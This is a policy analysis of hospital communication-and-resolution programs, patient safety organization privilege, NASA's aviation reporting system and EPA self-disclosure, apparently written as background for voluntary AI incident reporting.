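The study had no comparison hospitals, so it is hard to know how much of this the program caused. Claims were falling across Michigan from 2000 through 2007, and the 1994 reforms may have contributed. The health system's actuaries had predicted a stable rate of claims, but the actual rate was more than 25 percent lower. Total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 percent below their forecast. These differences are some evidence that the program had an effect, but weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

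Litigation rates and average payments can fall sharply without a working CRP, as they did at the University of Texas hospitals. These hospitals received training in disclosure but did not manage to set up programs. After Texas reformed its malpractice law in 2003, the share of their claims that became lawsuits fell from 54 percent to 31 percent, and the average payment fell from $290,992 to $90,429. AHRQ cautions that the data cannot show whether the reform caused these declines. Even so, a before-and-after study of a CRP in Texas might have attributed the whole decline to the program.

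The Michigan health system also did not record which claims began with its own disclosures, so the study's researchers could not tell whether some patients sought money only because the hospital had told them about an error. McMichael and colleagues suspected the same effect behind the extra lawsuits against nonsurgeons. If it occurred in Michigan, other changes more than offset it.

### The Massachusetts programs and their peers

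*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed 989 events from 2013 to 2015 at two academic medical centers and two of their community hospitals. Program staff recorded what happened in each case, and the researchers surveyed the clinicians involved. In 60 of the events, the patient had already given notice of a planned lawsuit. Nearly all the others came from reports of serious harm.

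The hospitals decided that 91 percent of the events did not qualify for compensation. Duff-Brown (2017), in *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology...*, explains that the care had met the accepted standard in about three-quarters of cases and that about a third of the injuries had not resulted from the care. One patient, for example, caught an infection in the hospital but died of something else. The median payment was $75,000 and the largest was $2 million. In 181 events, most of which did not qualify for compensation, the hospitals waived bills or made smaller gestures such as meal vouchers and gift cards.

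Only 5 percent of the events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit, but few would have even if the hospitals had said nothing. Engstrom writes in Jotwell that only 2 to 3 percent of people hurt by medical error ever seek compensation. The Massachusetts events were probably more serious than average, which makes the two figures hard to compare. Some claims may also have come later. AHRQ notes that malpractice claims frequently take five years to surface or be resolved, and Mello and colleagues published within five years of the earliest event.

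Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, examined claims at four Massachusetts hospitals before and after they adopted CARe. They also compared the trends with those at similar hospitals that had not adopted it, a comparison the first study lacked. The records ran from 2006, about six years before the program began, through 2017.

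Fierce Healthcare reported that the rate of new claims fell at the community hospitals and at one of the two academic centers, but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals. Spending on legal defense fell at both academic centers. The program did not significantly change the other trends the researchers measured, including the time to resolve a claim, and no hospital's liability record got worse.

These gains are much smaller than Michigan's. The hospitals differed, so the comparison group may not explain all of the gap, but the pattern would be expected if Michigan's figures included a general decline in malpractice claims. The 2018 study is the better guide to how a CRP affects liability. It suggests that a hospital can disclose errors and offer compensation without raising its costs, and that any savings will probably be limited.

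### Illinois and New York

The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago began its program, called the Seven Pillars, in 2006. Lambert, Centomani and colleagues (2016), in *The "Seven Pillars" response to patient safety incidents*, used an interrupted time series, which tests whether outcomes departed from their earlier trend once the program started. Incident reports nearly doubled and claims fell by half, and the changes lasted more than seven years. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for these results than for those of a simple before-and-after study, but the study again had no comparison hospital. According to AHRQ, the hospital's self-insurance fund went from a $30 million deficit to a $40 million surplus.

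The Illinois team then used a federal grant of about $3 million to try to repeat the result in ten community hospitals in the Chicago area. The training went ahead, but the team could get only a few months of claims data from some of the hospitals and reported no results. The hospitals' risk managers, who handle injuries and claims, were already busy and got no extra funding for the work. The National Academy of Medicine's *More hospitals begin to apply lessons from seven pillars process* also predicted that settlement offers would take longer at the community hospitals, because their liability coverage, unlike the university's, did not include their medical staff.

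The New York study is the most informative because the researchers recorded which steps the hospitals completed. Five New York City hospitals ran a communication-and-resolution program in their general surgery departments and recorded 125 events over 22 months, starting in September 2011. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* (2016) reports that staff held disclosure conversations in 92 percent of cases and explained the harm in 88 percent.

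The hospitals expressed sympathy in 64 percent of cases but acknowledged responsibility in only 13 percent, or about 16 cases, according to AHRQ's *New York State Unified Court System*. They had concluded that substandard care caused harm in 30 cases. Even if every acknowledgment was in one of those 30 cases, the hospitals did not acknowledge responsibility in nearly half of them.

The hospitals were even more reluctant to pay. They thought compensation beyond a waived bill was appropriate in nine of those 30 cases, and told the patient so in six. By 12 to 15 months after the process ended, 20 of the 125 cases had turned into claims or lawsuits. Eleven of the 20 involved harm from substandard care, and the hospitals had offered compensation in three of those 11.

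Some hospital staff said they feared that any mention of money would encourage claims. Others thought that negotiating with a patient who had no lawyer might look coercive. Malpractice insurers worried that disclosure would bring more claims, and risk managers had too much other work. The hospitals were more enthusiastic about another part of the same grant, in which judges with some medical training guided settlement talks after a patient had sued. They seem to have preferred bargaining with a lawyer in front of a judge to making the first offer themselves.

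Michigan ran its program for years without an apology law, so New York's lack of one cannot fully explain the missing offers. A program in Washington State suggests that the relationship between doctors, hospitals and insurers also matters. Five institutions there tried to run a CRP in which two or more insurers had to agree on each case, but it produced only 30 cases, too few to evaluate. Managers waited for an ideal first case or for someone else to go first. Doctors worried most that the state medical board would punish them, and an apology law that applies only to lawsuits would not prevent that.

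### How much the liability results prove

The most recent systematic assessment, a rapid review for AHRQ by Sokol-Hessner, Stewart and colleagues (2025) in *Making healthcare safer IV*, found eight studies covering only five programs (summary reprinted in the New York State Dental Association's *EHC Issues Report on Patient Safety Practices*, 2025). Programs that the reviewers considered the most robust, including those in Michigan, Illinois and Massachusetts, had fewer malpractice claims in four studies and lower defense costs in three. The reviewers rated the strength of that evidence as low, and found conflicting results on other costs and no significant harm. Kachalia, one of the reviewers, also co-wrote the Michigan study and both Massachusetts studies, so the review is not a fully independent check.

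The program that the Erlanger Health System in Tennessee started in 2009 had some of the most striking results. The American Association for Physician Leadership reports that annual claims fell by 66 percent and defense costs by 51 percent in a study covering 2004 to 2015. The federal reviewers put this study in their least robust group and judged that group's evidence insufficient.

Hospitals also chose whether to take part, and those that volunteered probably had leaders who already favored openness, and perhaps better safety records or better relations with patients. The two oldest robust programs, in Michigan and Illinois, were at academic centers that insured themselves. AHRQ concluded that nobody yet knew whether the model suits other hospitals, where the doctor, the hospital and their separate insurers may each gain by shifting the blame. The approach has since spread to a wider range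 of settings, including 16 sites in Massachusetts that use CARe, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Communication, resolution and apology programs gain momentum*. These sites include physician practices and have many different insurers. This shows that the program can operate in more settings, but not that it reduces claims there.

Still, liability costs have not soared in any evaluated program. Many hospitals stayed out because administrators feared that would happen if they told patients about errors nobody had noticed. Apology laws, by contrast, may have increased lawsuits against some doctors. Compensation is an obvious explanation for the difference, but none of these studies separates its effect from that of the investigation or the apology. Kachalia and colleagues warn that their Michigan results don't necessarily apply to a hospital that discloses errors but offers no compensation.

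### Whether early offers are fair

The hospital that caused an injury also investigates it, decides whether the care was substandard, and proposes the amount of compensation. A patient without a lawyer can hardly check any of those decisions. The patient may also still be recovering, not know what future care will cost, or feel grateful for an apology. A quick settlement could therefore let the hospital resolve a strong claim for less than it is worth.

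Some of the numbers fit that worry. After Michigan adopted its program, the number of patients it compensated fell from about 53 a year to 32, and the share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5 percent to 42.8 percent. In Massachusetts the median payment was $75,000, a third of the roughly $225,000 that Mello gave as the national median for patients who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015.

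Neither comparison proves underpayment. Patients who sue and win have probably suffered worse injuries on average, and they usually owe their lawyers a large share of the award. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that the Michigan hospital may have injured fewer people, or that an honest explanation may have satisfied some patients. Patients and their lawyers may also have been more willing to believe the hospital when it denied an error. But the researchers could not identify the cause, and they acknowledge that such a program may not always compensate injured patients.

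Supporters of CRPs reply, first, that patients should have lawyers. The Betsy Lehman Center advises hospitals to encourage patients to hire one whenever compensation is warranted. In Michigan, many plaintiffs' attorneys began charging by the hour when the hospital had admitted error, which costs the patient less than the usual percentage of the award. Lawyers also don't necessarily prevent a quick resolution. In Tennessee, 60 percent of the patients whose cases ended with an apology alone had lawyers, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Those cases made up 43 percent of the medical errors that the hospital explained to patients under its program. This could mean that patients wanted an explanation more than money, or that the hospital paid nothing for a large share of its errors.

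They also reply that the courts are a poor benchmark. Many injured patients never make a claim, and according to figures Engstrom gives in Jotwell, about 40 percent of those who hire a lawyer recover nothing. A modest offer within a year may be worth more to a disabled patient than a small chance of a large award much later. That is a good argument for making offers, but it doesn't show that any particular offer is adequate. Engstrom says researchers still have to find out whether offers are adequate and consistent, and cites only limited information on either question.

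So the fairness of these programs depends heavily on whether hospitals follow the advice about lawyers, which they are free to ignore. Someone outside the hospital could also review decisions that care was acceptable, since those decisions end most cases before compensation is discussed. In New York, most patients harmed by substandard care received no offer of compensation, which suggests that the lack of an offer may be a more common unfairness than a low one.

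### Policy since 2024

The US government encourages these programs without requiring them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the country's largest buyer of health care, has begun asking hospitals to attest whether they have an evidence-based communication and resolution program and whether they track its progress with standard metrics. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, call this a significant step but say that few organizations have developed highly reliable programs, despite wide support for the idea.

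Britain and the Australian state of Victoria have gone further and required candor with injured patients by law. Benjamin and Gallagher report that research on Victoria's law found it helped make practice more reliable, but that hospitals struggled to apply rigid requirements to complicated cases. They worry that a mandate could lead hospitals to treat disclosure as a formality. New York's hospitals came close to doing this without a mandate, since they completed the disclosure step far more often than the payment step.

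Some legislatures have instead passed laws that protect the information and apologies a hospital shares during a communication-and-resolution program. The evaluations from Michigan, Massachusetts, Illinois and New York cannot show how much difference such a law makes, because none compared similar programs with and without one.

### Whether hospitals learned from their errors

Supporters increasingly describe CRPs as safety programs. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that CRP investigations are more likely than traditional ones to expose safety risks because they don't have to wait for litigation. Boothman helped write the Michigan study while working for the health system. The argument is reasonable, and there is evidence for its early steps, but there is much less evidence that care became safer.

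Staff seem to report more incidents under these programs. Michigan's risk managers received 2,660 incident reports in fiscal year 2001, just before the program, and 15,650 in fiscal year 2008. These reports covered any event or concern, including near misses. Linking them to a program that tells patients about errors could have deterred staff from filing them, but it evidently didn't. However, reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, so something besides the program was also encouraging them. Reports also increased in Illinois, which makes it more plausible that open disclosure and internal reporting can grow together.

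The investigations also produced the kind of detail a candid report should contain. Of the 30 cases in which substandard care had caused harm, the New York hospitals found poor communication among staff in 17 and inattention in 13. Half involved a failure of the hospital's systems, and most involved an individual's failure too. For 44 percent of all 125 events, the hospitals identified a step that could improve safety.

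The Massachusetts investigations led some hospitals to introduce new labels for high-risk medications, colored socks for patients likely to fall, radio tags for surgical sponges, better interpreter services and a checklist for breech deliveries. These changes are sensible, and several came from looking at events that patients might never have complained about. Nobody has reported whether falls or lost sponges became less common afterward.

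Evidence on whether CRPs make patients safer is lacking throughout the literature. The AHRQ reviewers found no study of how CRPs affect patient safety outcomes. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a 2024 rapid review, covered 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, including five on CRPs or apology laws. None measured illness or death among patients. Gallagher called the link between CRPs and safety "largely theoretical" in 2018. Lauge Sokol-Hessner, who also supports the programs, said in a 2025 talk, *Associations between organizational communication & patients' experience of prolonged emotional impact*, that strong evidence of their effectiveness was lacking.

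The result closest to evidence of improved safety comes from Ascension Health, a Catholic hospital system that changed how five of its hospitals handle births. It trained staff in disclosure, but also introduced a standard procedure for shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during delivery. Reports of unexpected events in labor and delivery rose from 43 to 84 per 1,000 births, and the rate of high-risk malpractice events involving shoulder dystocia fell by half. The new procedure is more likely than the disclosure training to have caused the fall in harm. AHRQ did not have strong confidence in the results because Ascension had no comparison hospitals and did not clearly define its measure of harm.

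Experts disagree about whether communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs) should be judged by their effect on patient safety. Some members of the panel that considered the 2025 AHRQ review thought a CRP's main purpose was to spare patients, families and clinicians further distress after an injury. Another panelist pointed out that injured patients care a great deal about preventing the same thing from happening to someone else. Every panelist who voted still encouraged hospitals to adopt the most robust programs.

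It is also unclear how much hospitals learn from one another. The Betsy Lehman Center recommends sharing lessons across institutions "as appropriate", but a hospital can run every step of a CRP without telling anyone except the patient. Settlements may also restrict what the patient can say. Of 124 sampled malpractice settlements at University of Texas hospitals, 89 percent included a nondisclosure agreement. Those were ordinary settlements, since the Texas programs never got going, but they show how easily compensation can come with such a restriction. AONL's *Health care organizations should adopt CRPs* summarizes a commentary by Gallagher and Kachalia that lists balancing transparency with confidentiality privileges among the challenges hospitals face in adopting a CRP.

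Legal concerns also affect research on CRPs. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* calls for standard measures of how well the programs work and easier ways to share the data. One obstacle it discusses is that clinicians and hospitals worry that collecting these measurements could expose them to legal risk and hurt their reputations.

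## Confidential safety reporting in hospitals and aviation

Communication-and-resolution programs don't require a hospital that makes a mistake to warn other hospitals that might repeat it. Congress tried to address this with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, a hospital can send a frank account of an error to outside safety experts, and an injured patient's lawyer cannot obtain it. Aviation has an older program, in which pilots and other workers report mistakes to NASA and the regulator agrees not to use those reports to punish them.

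The hospital and aviation reporting programs both protect explanations of errors, which most apology laws do not. If fear of legal consequences is what keeps people silent, both programs should have produced many candid reports that other organizations could learn from.

### How a hospital's report becomes privileged

The act followed a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, which estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. The institute argued that fear of discovery discouraged hospitals from looking for and analyzing errors. Some states already had a privilege for peer review, in which doctors assess their colleagues' work. But these privileges varied, and a hospital could lose one by sharing its analysis with outsiders, according to Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), which asked the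 Supreme Court to hear a dispute about the act.

Congress created patient safety organizations (PSOs) to collect reports from hospitals and other providers and advise them on preventing errors. A hospital might report, for example, that a nurse gave a patient the wrong drug because two vials looked alike. A PSO can be a private company or a public body, but not a health insurer, and it must work with more than one provider. Hospitals choose whether to join one.

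1. The nurse enters an account of the mistake in the hospital's patient safety evaluation system, where the hospital gathers information for its PSO. Under federal rules, protection begins at this point if the hospital later sends the account on.
2. The hospital investigates and writes a root cause analysis, which explains why the mistake happened and how to prevent another.
3. The hospital sends the material to its PSO, which compares it with reports from other members and returns advice, such as storing the two drugs on separate shelves.
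4. The PSO may also pass the report to a national network of databases. A contractor removes identifying details before anyone analyzes it.

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* calls the protected material "patient safety work product". Nobody can obtain it through a subpoena, discovery or freedom-of-information laws, or use it as evidence in a civil case or a disciplinary hearing. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in identifiable form faces a penalty, originally up to $10,000 for each violation. The act therefore provides privilege, inadmissibility and confidentiality but not immunity, so a patient given the wrong drug can still sue.

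The act also addresses two problems that ordinary legal privileges leave open. A hospital keeps the protection when it shares its analysis in the ways the act permits, and it may not fire or demote an employee for reporting in good faith. In a criminal case, a judge can release the material after reviewing it privately, but only if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

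The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, billing information or other original records. It also doesn't cover information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from its PSO reporting, even if the hospital sends a copy to the PSO. This exclusion has caused most of the court disputes, because many states require hospitals to keep incident reports.

### Reports that the state requires anyway

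Luvetta Goff died from complications of elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital in 2011. A surgical nurse reported the event the same day in a web-based system that automatically forwarded reports to the hospital's patient safety organization (PSO) every 45 days. The hospital apparently kept no separate incident report. When Goff's estate sued and asked for the nurse's report, the surgeons argued that it was privileged.

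In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, Justice Scott (2014) rejected a lower court's ruling that the federal privilege covered only documents containing "self-examining analysis", because Congress had also protected data and reports. However, Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident reports, and Scott concluded that a hospital cannot make the required information privileged by storing it only in a protected system. The trial judge would have to read the nurse's report privately and separate the required information from anything privileged.

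Only two other justices fully joined Scott's opinion. Two dissenters agreed that the estate was entitled to the information but wanted the hospital to supply it from the records that state law required. They feared that hospitals would participate less if judges could search the protected system. The law firm Horty Springer's *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016) describes a later ruling in which the court rolled back Scott's narrow reading of the privilege. Under that ruling, a hospital can keep required information in the protected system, but it still has to meet the state's requirements, and whatever it needs to meet them is not privileged.

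In 2004, Florida's voters had gone further than Kentucky's regulators. More than 80 percent approved Amendment 7, which gives patients a constitutional right to see a hospital's records of "any adverse medical incident". The term includes near misses, since it covers mistakes that could have caused an injury.

In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, the family of Marie Charles, who had suffered a severe neurological injury, used this right to request records of earlier incidents at the hospital. The hospital handed over the reports it had filed with the state and two internal reports about Charles. It withheld other internal reports because they were in its patient safety evaluation system. An appeals court agreed that the withheld reports were privileged, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed in 2017. It treated the reports as separate from the federal program because state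 law required the hospital to create them.

The Florida court worried that hospitals would otherwise decide for themselves what patients could use in a lawsuit. It cited 2016 federal guidance describing some providers that had kept required records only in the protected system and then refused to release them, and others that had put a copy in the system and destroyed the original.

Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida replied that Amendment 7 was so broad that it would leave the federal privilege almost meaningless in the state. It argued that few hospitals would write critical analyses of their own work if a court could order their release. That is a fair objection to the breadth of the Florida right, but the documents in dispute were mainly incident reports that state law already required. On October 2, 2017, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer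 Review Not Protected*. It had also declined to hear the Kentucky surgeons' case, so what a federal privilege means still depends partly on the state.

In 2012, an Illinois appeals court held that Walgreens' reports of medication errors by three pharmacists were privileged. A state regulator had sought the reports from the pharmacy chain, which showed that it kept no other incident reports on medication errors. Scott distinguished the case because the opinion mentioned no Illinois rule requiring pharmacies to keep or file such reports.

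The clearest distinction so far between privileged and unprivileged records comes from another Kentucky case, *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*. Marietta Jones broke her hip in a fall at a hospital in 2022 and couldn't remember the accident because her illness had affected her mental state. The hospital had an 8-page incident report, written the day she fell, and a 40-page root cause analysis. Justice Bisig (2025) held that Jones could have the incident report, because state regulations required the hospital to track incidents, but that the entire root cause analysis was privileged, including the facts in it.

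The trial judge had ordered the hospital to release those facts because Jones's medical record did not explain where or how she fell. Bisig found no exception in the act for facts missing from the medical record, but noted that Jones could seek them by questioning witnesses and requesting other documents. A plaintiff can therefore learn what happened, though perhaps at greater cost, while the hospital's own explanation stays private.

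Under the same rule, an AI developer would put "Our agent entered your system" in the incident report and "because we left a credential exposed" in the privileged analysis. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires a company to keep two kinds of documents apart during a crisis, which is also difficult for companies investigating cyber breaches. A voluntary program can also protect less information when a state requires organizations to record more.

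### What hospitals did with the privilege

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has examined the program twice. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) surveyed a random sample of general hospitals, and 474 responded. More than half worked with a PSO, and 80 percent of those thought its feedback had helped prevent later errors. That is encouraging, but it reflects the hospitals' opinions rather than a measured fall in injuries.

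Some PSO reports have led to specific improvements. Doctors use a thin guidewire to thread a tube into a large vein, and sometimes accidentally leave the wire inside the patient. Researchers who reviewed PSO reports of these mistakes recommended a change to the device's design, which the manufacturer later adopted, according to Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida. A single hospital might see this mistake too rarely to recognize a design problem.

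HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concludes that the program "has fallen short" of national learning, despite successes at individual hospitals and health systems. Of the 108 patient safety organizations (PSOs) in 2023, 44 said in a federal survey that they worked with hospitals, and only three of those had sent data to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 event reports that year, while one PSO alone said it collected 500,000 a year.

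Fear of lawsuits explains some of this. Some hospitals doubt that the privilege will hold up in court, and conflicting state rulings have added to that doubt. Others worry that the health department will use the data to punish them, even though its agencies cannot see which hospital a report came from. These accounts come from interviews with only five PSOs, four hospitals and a few experts. In the larger 2019 survey, legal uncertainty was a challenge for about a quarter of the hospitals that worked with a PSO.

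The other obstacles are practical. Nearly all the hospitals that had not joined a PSO said in 2019 that the program duplicated other safety work. PSOs define harm differently and collect data in incompatible formats, but the national database accepts only one set of formats. Converting the data costs money, and PSOs get little in return because the database mostly produces broad trends, such as how often each type of event occurs.

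AHRQ, the agency that oversees the program, told inspectors in 2017 that removing identities had also limited the usefulness of the data and delayed its release. The database's public website opened in June 2019, almost fourteen years after Congress passed the act. A stronger privilege would not fix the formats, pay for the conversion or make anonymous data more informative.

Hospitals also fail to record many injuries, so they cannot share information about them. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports that inspectors found 299 injuries among 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had not recorded 49 percent of these injuries in their own reporting systems, compared with 86 percent in an earlier study published in 2012.

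Recording more injuries doesn't seem to have made patients much safer. In 2008, 27 percent of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm, compared with 25 percent in 2018. One likely reason, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, is that hospitals investigated few of the injuries they recorded and made changes after even fewer. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals also reported few of the recorded injuries to federal or state authorities.

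When inspectors asked why an injury was missing from the records, staff often replied that they did not consider it harm or did not normally record that kind of event. Only 8 percent of the missed events were ones that staff said their systems should have caught, according to TechTarget. This suggests that narrow definitions kept more injuries out of the records than deliberate concealment did. However, staff may be reluctant to tell a federal inspector that they feared a lawsuit, and a hospital that fears lawsuits may prefer a narrow definition of harm.

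Some patient advocates told HHS OIG that hospitals might also use the privilege to avoid accountability, by sending an event to a PSO solely to keep it from the patient and family. The inspectors did not establish whether this happens. But the act gives patients no role in the program, and four of the five PSOs interviewed had not adopted AHRQ's process for talking with patients after an injury. A hospital can therefore analyze an error and share the analysis with experts without explaining the error to the injured patient.

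### How pilots report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a 1974 airline crash that exposed how little safety information people in aviation shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach, but United had warned only its own pilots.

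The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the program, and NASA runs it. The FAA invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff to report something they did or saw.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, enters restricted airspace, and reports the mistake to NASA. The report form has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to ask questions. These analysts include current and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. They then return the strip without keeping a copy and delete other details that could identify anyone, so NASA no longer has a name to give the FAA. FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46E* describes this process.

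The pilot gets two kinds of protection. One is a use restriction, because the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to penalize the pilot. But a controller may have seen the plane on radar and told the FAA separately. In that case the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot meets the conditions that CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* reproduces:

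- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the pilot lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

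The returned strip is that proof. Environmental regulators offer companies a comparable reduction in penalties, but the aviation waiver applies to the person who made the mistake.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. An aviation accident generally means that someone died or was seriously hurt, or that the aircraft was badly damaged. NASA tells people not to submit reports of either, and forwards any it receives to the responsible agencies with the reporter's identity attached.

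These exclusions make the ASRS mainly a system for near misses and minor violations. Most of these events cause no injury that someone could sue over, so reporters have more reason to fear losing a license than losing a lawsuit. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so it would not stop a private lawsuit. The program is therefore useful evidence about how fear of regulators affects reporting, but weak evidence for McGregor's claim about liability.

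### What the number of reports can prove

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows at least that many people in aviation will describe their own mistakes to a government agency when the terms are clear and they trust the agency. They have good reason to trust NASA. The FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021) states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

The number of reports doesn't show how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report and several people may report the same event. Pilots often file to obtain the waiver, as AOPA explains, so the reports probably overrepresent violations that the FAA might discover and underrepresent dangerous events that broke no rule. If reports of airspace violations doubled, pilots might be making more mistakes, or controllers might be catching more of them and giving pilots a stronger reason to file.

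The number also does not show how many reports the waiver produced. No study compares aviation with and without the waiver. The FAA's policy covers the whole country, so researchers cannot compare states as they did for apology laws. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better equipment, training and accident investigations also contributed.

A safety report can be valuable even when nobody knows how often the problem occurs. If two crews misread the same chart, its publisher has good reason to correct it, even if many other crews read it correctly. NASA publishes its findings for the FAA, the aviation community and the public, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. An airline can therefore learn from a competitor's near miss without knowing which competitor was involved, an opportunity the pilots of TWA Flight 514 did not have.

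### Individuals and institutions

| | Patient safety organizations | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A hospital, which decides what to send from its staff's accounts and its own investigation | An individual, such as a pilot, controller or mechanic |
| Who receives the report | One of about 100 organizations, which the hospital chooses | NASA, which has no power to penalize the reporter |
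| Main protection | Privilege in lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings | The FAA cannot use the report and waives some penalties |
| What the reporter gets back | Advice from the PSO, but little from the national database | Published findings and a possible waiver |

A pilot who files a report benefits personally and quickly, because the report may save the pilot's license, and filling out the short form takes little effort. A hospital pays staff to investigate an error and prepare the report, and in return it gets advice and a legal privilege that a state court may later narrow. It gains almost nothing more if its patient safety organization (PSO) forwards the report to the national database. This difference in incentives may explain the two programs' results at least as well as the difference in legal protection.

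Individual reports are limited by what the reporter knows. A pilot can describe misreading a chart while tired, but may not know why the airline scheduled the crew that way or whether managers had ignored earlier complaints. A hospital can interview everyone involved and examine its own policies, as the 40-page analysis of Jones's fall suggests. The institution can usually give a fuller account of the causes, but it has more opportunity to omit embarrassing ones.

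Having a single recipient also helps because NASA can compare reports from every airline, while hospital reports are scattered among PSOs that classify the same event differently. NASA's independence from the regulator matters too. The FAA started the program in 1975 and handed the reports to NASA the next year so that people would not have to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. Hospitals have a similar fear about the national database, which belongs to the department that pays for Medicare patients, and the technical safeguards have not fully reassured them.

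*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for reporting AI incidents, based partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards but doesn't enforce them, would probably run the hub, as NASA runs the ASRS. Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report, and could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff.

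However, the proposal lacks much of what protects pilots. It has no penalty waiver and would let NIST share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues say only that the government should take steps to minimize retribution against organizations that report voluntarily. A developer's lawyer would want to know what those steps are before approving a candid report.

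## Environmental violations that companies report themselves

A company that discovers its own pollution violation is in much the same position as an AI developer after an incident. Its managers and lawyers have to decide whether to tell an agency that can fine the company, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA decides alone. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Researchers have used the agency's records to study which companies report, what they report and whether they pollute less afterward.

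### What EPA forgives

Suppose a factory had to test its waste regularly and skipped the tests for several months. The penalty would normally have two parts. One recovers what the factory saved by not testing, say $20,000. The other punishes the factory according to how serious the violation was, say $80,000. Under its Audit Policy, EPA can waive the second part, called the gravity-based penalty (EPA, 2000), but can still collect the first. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) explains that if EPA waived both parts, a company would have a reason to break the rules deliberately and then confess.

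The factory has to meet nine conditions to avoid the whole $80,000. As EPA describes them, the company must show that:

- it found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system;
- the discovery did not come from monitoring that the law already required;
- it told EPA in writing within 21 days;
- it came forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway;
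- it corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days;
- it took steps to prevent a recurrence;
- it had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its sites in the past five;
- the violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement;
- it cooperated with the agency.

The 21 days begin when any employee has good reason to believe a violation may have occurred, so the deadline can pass before senior managers hear about it. If an employee noticed the missing tests by chance, the factory would fail only the first condition. EPA would then waive 75 percent of the gravity-based penalty, and the factory would owe up to $40,000 in total instead of $100,000. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the other eight conditions.

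The policy is therefore a limited immunity from one agency's penalties. It doesn't stop a neighbor from suing. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (2005), EPA says it will not routinely ask for companies' audit reports, but it has consistently refused to make them privileged. Like the aviation penalty waiver, the policy excludes the most harmful events, which are the ones most likely to end in a lawsuit.

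### Mostly paperwork violations

Toffel and Short report in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008) that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Most disclosed violations seem to be minor. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined every case in EPA's Audit Policy docket from 1994 to 1999, and Stafford reports that more than 90 percent of the violations they found there concerned reporting or recordkeeping. Pfaff and Sanchirico also found that the violations companies disclosed were less serious than those EPA discovered itself, as measured by fines before any reduction under the policy.

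A missing report can still be dangerous, for example if local officials never learn that a site holds large amounts of toxic chemicals. The docket is also incomplete. EPA's office for six Midwestern states listed 31 self-disclosure cases on its website, but Stafford found only seven of them in the docket. Some companies did disclose more serious violations, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and a failure to install pollution controls.

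The terms of the policy help explain why most disclosures are minor. A company that forgets to file a form saves almost nothing, so the waiver removes nearly all of its penalty, but a company that operates for years without an expensive filter would still owe the money it saved. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggested that companies might confess to small violations as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract regulators from bigger problems.

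### Whether companies confess if nobody is likely to catch them

Stafford models the decision as a comparison of costs. A company that has found a violation will disclose it if

R < s × F

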